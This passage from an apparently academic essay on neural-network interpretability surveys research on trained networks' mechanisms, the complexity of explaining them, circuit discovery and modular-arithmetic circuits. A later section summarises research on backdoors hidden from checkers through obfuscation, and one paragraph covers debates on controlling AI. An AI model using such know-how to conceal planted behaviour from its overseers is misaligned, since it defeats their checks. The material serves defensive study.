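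Kumar and colleagues built the architecture from an orderly solution, so it could represent that solution. Gradient descent found a different solution with the same output. This is the clearest direct support for step 3 as it applies to implementations.

### How far the skull generalises

Each network had to reproduce one picture, and training covered all 65,536 of its pixels, so no new cases were left to reveal a patchwork that happened to fit. Wolfram's experiment has the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if one network had to draw two skulls, or trillions of them. They suggest that at some point representing symmetry once might become more efficient, but that more pictures might only produce a larger patchwork.

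The search that produced the original networks is an equally unusual standard of comparison. On Picbreeder, each generation consisted of altered networks, and people kept the alterations they liked. A network whose weights controlled recognisable features would have had more attractive descendants, so human choice indirectly rewarded the property that the weight sweeps measure. The skull's ancestors acquired symmetry between the 20th and 36th steps, long before any of them looked like a skull, and all later changes built on that symmetry.

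So the comparison doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. An earlier study by Woolley and Stanley suggests that the fixed target matters more. They ran the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as explicit targets instead of human selection, and got networks with many more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues specifically blame "conventional" training towards a single objective, and leave open that gradient descent could do better if used differently.

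Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, later trained a network on the butterfly and got the same disorder. They got more regular units, though not from every starting point, when they added to the objective a reward for responses that a second, small network can compress.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues, working independently of the first group, kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, drew new values for the remaining weights and trained it again. With suitable settings, gradient descent now produced partly ordered features, many of them symmetric. They also started from densely connected networks, and whenever two units in the same layer responded alike, they removed one. In one case this cut 5,477 weights to 343, and clearer, more symmetric patterns emerged. Three standard methods of removing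 weights did not produce similar patterns in networks reduced to the same size.

Do and colleagues measured order by changing each weight and having an AI model judge whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score peaked at an intermediate number of layers, which differed from picture to picture. An AI model's judgments are imprecise, and wiring taken from an evolved network carries information about the solution. Still, the amount of order varied greatly among networks that could all draw the picture, so the ability to draw it can't explain why some were disorderly.

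Order also affects what a network does when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function |x|, which gives the size of a number without its sign. Two small networks make the idea concrete:

y = k(relu(x) + relu(−x)), with k = 1
y = a·relu(x) − b·x, with a = 2 and b = 1

Both networks compute |x| exactly. Suppose we train them further on examples that all have positive x and fit a slope of 1.5. In the first network, gradient descent raises k to 1.5, which also steepens the negative side to match. In the second, the slope for positive x is a − b, so gradient descent raises a to 2.25 and lowers b to 0.75. This flattens the negative side to a slope of size 0.75, although none of the new examples have negative x.

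Lehman and Stanley built symmetric networks by hand and trained others from scratch, then repeatedly retrained both kinds on one side only, towards a new slope and back. The hand-built networks preserved the other side much better, and the Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage over their trained copies. The advantage depended on the new task fitting the old structure, and retraining could break the symmetry even in a well-organised network if the new slope was too far from the old one.

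These experiments show that the two kinds of network differ objectively. But an entangled network can still be understandable. A reader can fully understand the second formula for |x|, for example, and predict how retraining will change it. Sheppard and colleagues also warn against assuming that a representation is bad because people can't interpret it, since it might be excellent but use terms that nobody has yet learned to recognise.

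### Brackets that cancel

In *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (2023), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues found networks of this kind among small transformers they had trained on a language task, strings of nested brackets of several types. To continue a string correctly, a network has to know which of the brackets still open was opened last. A natural solution is to attend to that bracket, and a picture of the attention weights would then reveal the method.

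Wen and colleagues proved that very different solutions work equally well, including some in which a layer's attention pattern is almost random. Suppose the string so far is "( [ ]", an earlier layer has marked each bracket with its type and nesting depth, and an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket contribute equal and opposite amounts. If attention spreads evenly over the whole string, the two square brackets cancel and only the round one remains, so the network can detect that a round bracket is still open. If several brackets are open, it can identify the deepest.

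In practice, standard training produced accurate transformers with widely varying attention patterns, and many showed no sign of the natural solution, even when Wen and colleagues severely restricted the architecture.

Such a network has an intelligible mechanism that can be explained in a few sentences, but it is visible only to someone who considers how the layers work together. Someone who looked only at the attention weights might conclude that no such mechanism existed. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of step 3, in which training often passes over the mechanism people expect. It also shows that part of the apparent disorder in a trained network can come from looking at one piece at a time.

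### Signs of order and disorder in language models

The evidence about large models is less direct, because nobody can draw a language model's response to every input. Kumar and colleagues looked for tasks that a model could do in one setting but not in another, when the change of setting should not matter. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three tries out of three. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered 10 every time. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers, but could not do the same with the words of a sentence.

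Such failures suggest that a model lacks one shared procedure for the task, but they are weak evidence about mechanisms. A model could have a single procedure for adding and not use it when the question is about geese. Successes are just as hard to interpret. GPT-4 answered the question about the animals correctly, which might mean that one procedure had replaced several, or that more training had fixed only this failure. Correct output doesn't show which happened, since the trained skull network also gets every pixel right.

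Later models are still inconsistent. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 percent less well when researchers altered a prompt without changing its meaning. But they also cite several studies that found regular geometric arrangements inside language models for counting, colours and the days of the week. Gradient descent produced this kind of structure, which the trained skull lacks, without any human breeder.

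Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount of data may explain both findings. When a model has seen few examples, many functions fit them, and most of the available mechanisms may be patchworks. With many examples, a single shared mechanism may be the easiest way to fit them all. In support, they cite the finding that grokking takes exponentially more steps as the training set shrinks. If they are right, a single model could be orderly on arithmetic and disorderly on a subject that few people have written about. They do not test this idea on a language model.

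## Why no method can explain every program, and what that means for trained networks

Some trained networks may contain an orderly mechanism that nobody knows how to find. Step 4 of the argument is that no general method could explain them all, and its defenders usually appeal to Rice's theorem.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem is about what a program computes, regardless of how it computes it. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, call a property *extensional* if programs that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. Whether a program ever outputs 1 is extensional. Running time is *intensional*, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. The two parity networks, with 10 and 512 hidden units, share every extensional property but differ in many intensional ones.

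Rice's theorem states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's input-output behavior has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none have.

The proof builds on the halting problem, which Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program would eventually stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

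Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever outputs 1. We could then find out whether a program M stops on an input w by writing a new program T that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then outputs 1. T outputs 1 exactly when M stops on w, so the checker's answer about T would tell us whether M stops. This would solve the halting problem, so the checker can't exist either.

The same trick works for other extensional properties. Instead of outputting 1, T runs some program that has the property in question. (If a program that never outputs anything already has the property, T runs one that lacks it.)

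Dantsin and Wolpert proved a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks with unlimited memory. Their machine has an endless row of registers, each able to hold a whole number of any size. Like a recurrent network, it can add vectors, multiply them by matrices and apply ReLUs. It also has basic instructions for counting and for jumping to another part of its program. Any Turing machine can be translated into one of these machines and back, so Rice's theorem applies to them too. For example, no program can decide for every such machine whether it is robust, meaning that a small enough change in its input changes its output only slightly.

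The counting and jumping instructions alone would be enough for this result. They aren't necessary, though, because recurrent networks are Turing complete without them if their numbers have unlimited precision.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that always gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Dantsin and Wolpert point out that people can still design tests for restricted classes of networks, just as they can build verified software. In 2009, for example, researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes answering "don't know".

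Verified software is an encouraging example, but programmers usually write it with the proof in mind, whereas nothing in ordinary training makes a network easy to prove things about.

There is a similar dispute about controlling AI. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no one can guarantee control over an arbitrary intelligent machine, because a general method for doing so would solve the halting problem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that Rice's theorem does not, in general, rule out deciding whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. Fox agrees that certainty would require a formal proof, a very demanding standard, but thinks people may be able to meet it for some designs and some requirements, such as being able to switch a system off.

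Rice's theorem also doesn't apply directly to mechanisms, because it covers what a program computes, not how. A defender of step 4 could reply that a full account of a program's mechanism should reveal whether the program ever outputs 1. A method that explained every program would then let us check this for every program, which the theorem rules out.

But people can fully understand a mechanism without being able to answer such questions. For example, a program might go through the even numbers, starting with 4, and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. It's a few lines long, and a schoolchild could follow every step. Whether it ever stops depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. Rice's theorem rules out a general method of predicting what programs will do in unlimited time, which is a much stronger demand than knowing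 how they work.

Real networks are also finite. A forward pass always finishes, and a language model accepts only finitely many prompts, so in principle a program could run the model on all of them and list the outputs. That list would answer every question that depends only on the forward pass's inputs and outputs.

Even a ReLU network whose inputs can vary continuously is decidable. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with k units has at most 2^k on-off patterns. Within each pattern, the output is a linear function of the input, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest values.

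Nobody could carry out either procedure on a large model, because there are far too many possible prompts, and a hundred units already allow about 10³⁰ patterns. So for a single forward pass, the difficulty is the amount of computation required, which depends on whether there are shortcuts.

### A formula inside a network

Here is a logical formula about three switches:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃)

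Each bracket is a clause, which is true if at least one of its three parts is true. The whole formula is true if all the clauses are true. A small ReLU network can test this:

h₁ = relu(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)
h₃ = relu(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)
output = relu(1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃)

The first clause is false only if all three switches are down, so h₁ is 1 for that setting and 0 otherwise. Similarly, h₂ is 1 only for the setting that makes the second clause false (up, up, down), and h₃ is 1 only for the setting that makes the third false (up, down, up). The network outputs 1 for the other five settings. So asking whether the network ever outputs 1 is the same as asking whether any setting makes the formula true.

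With three switches, anyone can check all eight settings. With 100 switches and 400 clauses of the same kind, the network still needs only 401 units, but trying every setting at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

This problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" is quick to verify given the right evidence, which here is a setting that works. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, where "fast" means that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

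The structure of the 401-unit network is easy to understand, however. Each hidden unit detects whether a particular clause is broken, and the output unit checks that none are. Yet even the person who built the network may have no practical way to find out whether it ever outputs 1.

If the switches become sliders, setting every slider to 0.5 makes this network output 1 whatever the formula, because none of the clause units respond. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, fixes this by adding units that treat a half-raised switch as neither up nor down. No slider setting then satisfies more clauses than the switch setting it rounds to. This version needs 1,201 units for 100 variables and 400 clauses, so the problem is just as hard for networks with continuous inputs.

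### Explaining a decision

The same kind of difficulty arises in explaining why a model made a particular decision. Suppose a bank's model approves or refuses loans using yes-or-no facts about the applicant. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard it is to answer four questions about such a decision for three kinds of model. These are decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that never repeat a question on one path; perceptrons, which are single units that compare a weighted sum with a threshold; and ReLU networks with any number of layers.

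| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could changing at most k facts reverse the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer facts guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂-complete |
| Do these particular facts guarantee the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| If these facts are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

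"Polynomial" means a fast method exists. For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer can be verified quickly, for example by pointing to a single applicant for whom the supposed guarantee fails. Theorists believe that Σ₂-complete problems would stay hard even for someone who could solve any NP problem instantly. #P-complete problems require counting solutions, which theorists believe is harder still.

The formula network shows why the first question is hard. Suppose the bank used that network and refused an applicant. Any change that reversed the decision would have to make the formula true, so finding out whether such a change exists means finding out whether the formula can be made true.

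Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another if questions like these are easier to answer for it. By this standard, decision diagrams are more interpretable than ReLU networks on all the questions, and perceptrons are more interpretable than ReLU networks on the first three. A finer analysis also suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. This agrees with common opinion in the field, but Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

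Caution is justified here, because a model can be easy to explain even when some questions about it are hard to compute. A perceptron, for example, is a points system in which an applicant gets points for each fact and needs a certain total to pass. Few models are easier to explain, but counting the combinations of facts that reach the total is #P-complete.

### How much of the difficulty comes from universality

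Researchers have since found similar difficulties in other models that are far from universal. Ensembles, for example, combine the votes of several models. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved that all the questions in the table are hard for an ensemble of just two linear models (perceptrons).

Combining two models can create a hard problem. Suppose one outputs yes if the chosen items weigh at least a certain amount, and the other outputs yes if they weigh at most that amount. If both must output yes for the combined answer to be yes, that answer can be yes only if some set of items weighs exactly that amount. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete in general.

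A few decision trees (decision diagrams whose branches never rejoin) are easier to analyze. Every input leads to one endpoint in each tree, so three trees with 100 endpoints each have at most a million combinations to check. With many trees, the questions become hard again even if every tree is tiny, because each tree could test one clause of a formula.

Wurm gives an even clearer example, using networks whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged. These networks can compute only linear functions, and the usual verification questions about them can be answered quickly. But if the weights are uncertain within small ranges, finding out whether the output could reach a forbidden value becomes at least as hard as any problem in NP. The problem is much more complicated because the unknown weights in successive layers multiply one another. Universality can't be the cause, because these networks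 aren't universal.

However, limiting how a model combines its inputs can make it easier to explain. In an additive model, a separate component scores each input, and the model adds up the scores. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, showed that the first three questions in the table can be answered quickly for additive models if each input has only a few possible values. This is true even if every component is a neural network.

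Suppose such a model has 20 inputs with ten possible values each, and someone wants to know whether certain facts guarantee approval. The other inputs may have up to 10²⁰ combinations, but because the components don't interact, each input can be checked separately for the value that lowers the score most. This takes at most 200 evaluations. If the model still approves when all the other inputs have those values, it approves for every other combination too.

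Counting the combinations that lead to approval is still hard (#P-complete). If the inputs vary continuously and the components are neural networks, the first three questions become hard again, partly because finding the lowest output of a single component can be difficult.

An additive model also can't compute everything an ordinary network can. It can't compute the rule for the staircase lamp, for example, because the effect of one switch depends on the other. So a model's expressive power is somewhat connected to how hard it is to explain, but the connection is too weak to support the strong conclusion. Some questions are hard to answer even about models that are far from universal, and the formula network shows that a question can be hard even when the mechanism is perfectly clear.

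### Searching for circuits

Much of mechanistic interpretability is a search for circuits, connected parts of a network that compute something together. A circuit is *sufficient* for an input if switching off all the other units leaves the network's output unchanged.

A search for a circuit in a network with only 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets of units to choose from. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of this search are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This includes finding a sufficient circuit below a given size, even for a single input. Using a shallow network doesn't remove the difficulty. For many versions, even finding an approximately optimal circuit is hard.

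Some less ambitious searches are fast. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that works and contains at least one unit it needs to work, though other units may be superfluous. One can be found by listing the network's units and removing them from the top of the list down. The circuit works with no units removed and presumably fails with all of them removed, so at some point removing one more unit must break it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a unit in about ten tests for a network with 1,000 units.

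In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a small example to show how much the meaning of "minimal" matters. Six units compute the following from two bits, and the network combines their outputs with XOR:

v₁ = x₂
v₂ = x₁
v₃ = x₁
v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂
v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂

Two equal bits cancel under XOR, so the whole network outputs x₂. The first five units are a quasi-minimal circuit because removing v₁ breaks it. The first three are minimal in a stricter sense, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But v₂ and v₃ cancel, so removing both leaves v₁, which still computes x₂. The pair v₂ and v₄ also computes x₂ and needs both units, but it is not the smallest circuit because v₁ alone is enough.

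Stricter kinds of minimality take more work. Ensuring that every remaining unit is necessary can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of units, or around a million for 1,000 units. Even then, the result may be like v₁, v₂ and v₃, where two units can be removed together even though neither can be removed alone.

Each test can also be difficult. A circuit that matches the network on a sample of inputs may fail on slightly different ones, so Hadad and colleagues look for circuits that provably match it throughout a continuous region of inputs. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and use a verification program to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance.

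They did this for image networks commonly used to test verification programs. Circuits they found by sampling, in contrast, could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. The image networks are much smaller than language models, and the guarantees cover only the chosen regions. Still, these results show that researchers can sometimes solve a problem for trained networks even though it is hard in general.

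### Hard cases and typical cases

A hardness theorem is about the worst case. If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most experts believe, every fast method must fail on some networks. The networks in the proofs encode logical formulas chosen to be difficult, and nobody has shown that training on text or images produces networks like them.

Even for formulas, the problems that arise in practice can be easier than the worst case. Engineers check computer chips with automatic solvers, which often solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables because formulas that describe real chips contain regularities the solvers can use. A trained network might also contain helpful regularities, especially if training favours simple functions. But a function can be regular even if the mechanism that computes it isn't, as the trained skull network showed.

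Adolfi and colleagues argue for studying the worst case because researchers don't yet know which assumptions about real networks would be justified. They also think experiments suggest real circuit searches are at least this hard, since existing methods often produce conflicting results or find circuits that don't match the model. That evidence is suggestive, but the results may also conflict because the methods involve different choices, such as whether to set units outside the circuit to zero or to their average values.

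A result by Mojtaba Soltanalian, which Wurm describes, gives a stronger reason for pessimism. Soltanalian showed that, under a standard assumption, exact verification of ReLU networks remains hard on average after a little random noise is added to every weight. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on exact weights, and many networks with weights close to those of a hard network are also hard to verify. But the result starts from networks that someone could have designed to be difficult, so it doesn't show that training produces networks close to them.

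People often don't need an exact answer either. Counting the combinations that lead to approval is #P-complete, but you can estimate the proportion by trying 1,000 random combinations. The estimate will be within about three percentage points of the truth 95 percent of the time, however complicated the model is. Sampling is much less useful for finding rare failures, since a dangerous response that occurs once in a billion prompts will almost certainly not appear in the sample.

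Knowing a model's structure can make exact answers practical to compute. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test inputs, 11of the blocks were enough to recover every prediction. Simas then checked all 4.3 billion possible inputs and found that 15 blocks were necessary.

Each endpoint of the tree corresponds to a box of allowed values with a single prediction. If two boxes with different predictions overlap on all the blocks that someone wants to keep, those blocks aren't enough to determine the prediction. Comparing pairs of boxes therefore shows whether a set of blocks is enough for every input, without running the tree on each one. For an arbitrary logic circuit, even deciding whether a single input variable is unnecessary is coNP-complete. Most of the 4.3 billion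 inputs to the tree don't look like digits, however, so whether the four extra blocks matter depends on what people use the classifier for.

### Implementations that hide how they work

Cryptographers have found a way to deliberately make mechanisms unreadable. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a logic circuit as another circuit with the same outputs. If two circuits have the same size and the same outputs, no efficient program can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. As Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) recount in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, research on the idea began in 2001, and in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an efficient obfuscator from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

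Suppose someone writes the counting and recognising methods for parity as logic circuits, adds idle gates to the smaller circuit until both are the same size, and obfuscates them. If the assumptions are correct, no feasible analysis can reveal which method either obfuscated circuit started from. A large enough neural network can implement any logic circuit exactly, so the same is true of some networks.

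This strongly supports step 2 as it applies to implementations. Parity has a very short description, but its implementation can still conceal how it works from someone who can read every weight. Obfuscation doesn't necessarily hide the function, since anyone can try all 1,024 settings of ten switches and notice that the output is parity. It also works on ordinary software, so it gives no more reason to call networks inherently opaque than to call programs inherently opaque. And the circuit is opaque only to some people, since whoever obfuscated it still has the original.

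Hidden workings can be a security problem because someone could alter a model so that it behaves differently only on rare inputs. Christiano and colleagues asked when a checker, given a complete description of a model and a particular input, can tell whether that input triggers such behaviour. In their setting, the triggering input is chosen at random, and the altered model must agree with the original on nearly all other inputs.

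They proved that an efficient checker exists for any class of functions that a program can efficiently learn from examples. For the class of all logic circuits of polynomial size, no efficient checker exists, provided that efficient obfuscators and one-way functions do. (One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.)

In the positive half of the theorem, the checker can learn a fresh function from the model's answers on ordinary inputs, then compare that function with the model on the suspicious input. It repeats this with new examples and takes a majority vote. This may detect planted behaviour without anyone understanding how the model works.

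This also doesn't imply that every trained network is easy to check. "Efficiently learnable" here means that a single learning method succeeds for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. Gradient descent may learn one useful function even if it can't learn every function that the same architecture can represent.

The negative result doesn't show that trained networks are obfuscated. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their cryptographic construction, but much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that people studying a trained model may have more information than the checker in the theorem. In their hard example, detection would be easy for someone with the secret key used to build the circuit. Developers have no such key to a trained model, but they have the training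 data and can save the weights at every stage, which may be enough to reveal behaviour that is hard to detect from the final weights alone.

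## What has been recovered from trained networks, and how far the explanations are unique

Although training could in principle produce networks as unreadable as an obfuscated circuit, researchers have worked out how a few small networks compute their answers. The best-studied example does arithmetic on a circle.

### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, the count starts again at a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after 9 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Like the transformer that learned division modulo 97, this one memorised the training pairs first. It solved the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

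They then worked out from the weights and activations how it adds. Imagine a dial with 113 marks and one hand. The hand's position represents a number, but each increase of 1 moves the hand k marks instead of one. The network uses five such dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine and a sine give the position of a hand, so for each dial the network computes

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

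for the first number, a, and the same for the second, b. The attention step and the hidden units then combine the two hands using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights score each possible answer c by summing cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five dials. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the right answer scores 5 if all the dials count equally.

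With only one dial, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 8 steps of 14 marks move the hand almost exactly once around the dial. Over all five dials, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the error sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 percent. They also found ten directions in the hidden layer that correspond to the five cosines and five sines. Keeping only these directions halved the error, and removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing. So the account covers nearly everything the network needs, and the parts it leaves out made the network's predictions slightly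 worse.

The same method also appears in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures by combining periodic features through trigonometric identities.

Training didn't reward Nanda and colleagues' network for being readable, so the network is a counterexample to the idea that training for performance always produces something unintelligible. But it's a small counterexample, because the analysis took a lot of manual work and mathematicians already understood the task completely.

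### Clocks and pizzas

Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks add in another way. They called the first method a clock and the new one a pizza. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains, a clock network has to multiply parts of the two hands' positions to add their angles, whereas a pizza network simply adds the positions:

[cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)]

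This point lies in the same direction from the centre as the midpoint between the tips of the two hands. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 2 and 4, and 1 and 5, both add up to 6 and have midpoints in the direction of 3. The pair 7 and 11 also adds up to 6 on the clock, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. Pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the rest of the network only needs to identify the line. Opposite numbers, such as 0 and 6, have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet, so the network needs other frequencies to handle them.

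The method a network learned depended on its training settings, and some networks contained both methods. The choice of method therefore looked rather arbitrary, even for a task as simple as addition.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza methods are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people find a number from its remainders. For example, one can find 11 + 8 modulo 15 by dividing the total, 19, by 3 and by 5. Dividing by 3 leaves 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. Dividing by 5 leaves 4, so the answer must also be 4, 9 or 14, and only 4 is on both lists.

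The number 113 is prime, so it has no smaller cycles of this kind, but the dials provide approximate ones. On the dial with k = 14, numbers that are 8 apart put the hand in almost the same place. A unit that follows this dial responds about equally to the right answer and to answers 8 too high or too low. On the dial with k = 41, the near matches are 11 apart. Units on different dials respond most to different sets of answers, and only the right answer is in every set.

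McCracken and colleagues also worked out how many dials a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random for numbers modulo n, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, four frequencies are enough to give the right answer a lead of a tenth at least half the time. If n were ten times as large, a network would need only about two more. In experiments with many values of n, the number of frequencies that networks learned did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. Some one-layer networks instead learn every possible frequency, which had puzzled earlier researchers. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own encoding of the inputs, sharply reduces the number of frequencies.

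However, their algorithm is a loose template. They prove that any first-layer unit that follows a cosine responds to an approximate cycle of this kind, so the evidence for the template is mostly evidence that units follow cosines. Whether the clock and pizza algorithms count as the same depends on the question being asked. Both narrow down the answer in the same way, but only the pizza performs poorly on opposite numbers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) applies Marr's distinction between a system's goal, its algorithm and the physical or software details that implement the algorithm. Clocks and pizzas have the same goal, but researchers can disagree about where the algorithm ends and the details begin.

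### Rearranging five objects

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The numbers modulo 113 also form a group under addition, so Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked in *A Toy Model of Universality* whether networks learn all groups by the same method.

The proposed method replaces each rearrangement with a matrix (a square table of numbers), chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. In the simplest one for five objects, each matrix is a single number, which is 1 if an even number of swaps produces the rearrangement and −1 if an odd number does. Another uses four-by-four matrices.

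To score an answer c, the network combines the two input rearrangements, undoes c, and adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. For the four-by-four matrices, this sum is the number of objects that end up where they started, minus one. The score is 4 if c is right, because all five objects return to their places, and at most 2 if c is wrong, because at most three do. When the group is clock arithmetic, the matrices describe rotations and this becomes the trigonometric method.

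Chughtai and colleagues found that the two representations just described accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in one network's output scores, and that deleting the rest did not increase the error. Networks consistently used representations across groups and architectures, but which ones they learned and in what order varied with the random starting weights. Someone who had studied one network would therefore know what kind of mechanism to expect in the next, but not which representations it would use.

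*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) analysed the same kind of network on the same task and reported a different algorithm. In their account, a typical hidden unit tests one fact about the answer, such as whether it moves the second object to the fourth place. If the answer makes that move, the unit's two inputs cancel. Otherwise, the unit raises the network's scores for the 96 rearrangements that don't make the move. The combined output of many such units singles out one answer.

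Two teams had examined the same kind of small network, and each had backed its explanation with experiments. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions were true of the individual units in every network they examined, but that neither explained how the units work together.

The two accounts had missed a small set of points that the matrices only rearrange. For the four-by-four matrices, the set has five evenly spaced points, one for each object. The network has a hidden unit for every ordered pair of points, including each point paired with itself, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 units. This also explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned a second four-by-four representation much less often. The smallest set for that representation has ten points, so a complete circuit would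 need 100 units. Training seems more likely to produce the smaller mechanism, although both give the right answers.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

Wu and colleagues compared explanations by using them to prove how accurate the networks are, an idea from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a network on every input establishes its exact accuracy. Understanding the mechanism should make it possible to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with a much shorter calculation.

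Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, and the network then copies what it attends to.

Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A proof that treats the attention step, the copying step and a direct path from input to output separately takes about 34 million and guarantees 95.3 percent on average. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, including the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. The best of these take about 2 million operations but guarantee only 70.2 percent, and some other short proofs guarantee almost nothing.

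The guarantees weaken because the weights contain small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 rods are each 1 centimetre too long or too short, at random. Their total length will typically be off by about 10 centimetres, because most of the errors cancel. But a guarantee made without measuring the rods has to allow for an error of 100 centimetres. A tighter guarantee requires measuring them, which takes longer.

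In the transformers, the attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices. The main pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so the irregularities hardly matter. But a proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to allow for the four sets of errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the guarantee useless. Multiplying the matrices out gives a good bound but makes the proof longer.

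Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, part of an ordinary trained network lacks transparent structure, as step 2 says. This lack of structure matters to someone who needs a guarantee for every input, and would matter more in a network with many layers. Someone who would accept an estimate of typical behaviour can mostly ignore it, and Gross and colleagues suggest developing methods for making such estimates.

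Wu and colleagues applied the same test to 100 networks trained to combine rearrangements. Their explanation let them guarantee at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For roughly half, it gave no guarantee. They inspected these and found that many had incomplete or irregular versions of the circuit. They say they understand only about half of the networks, though all 100 get essentially every answer right.

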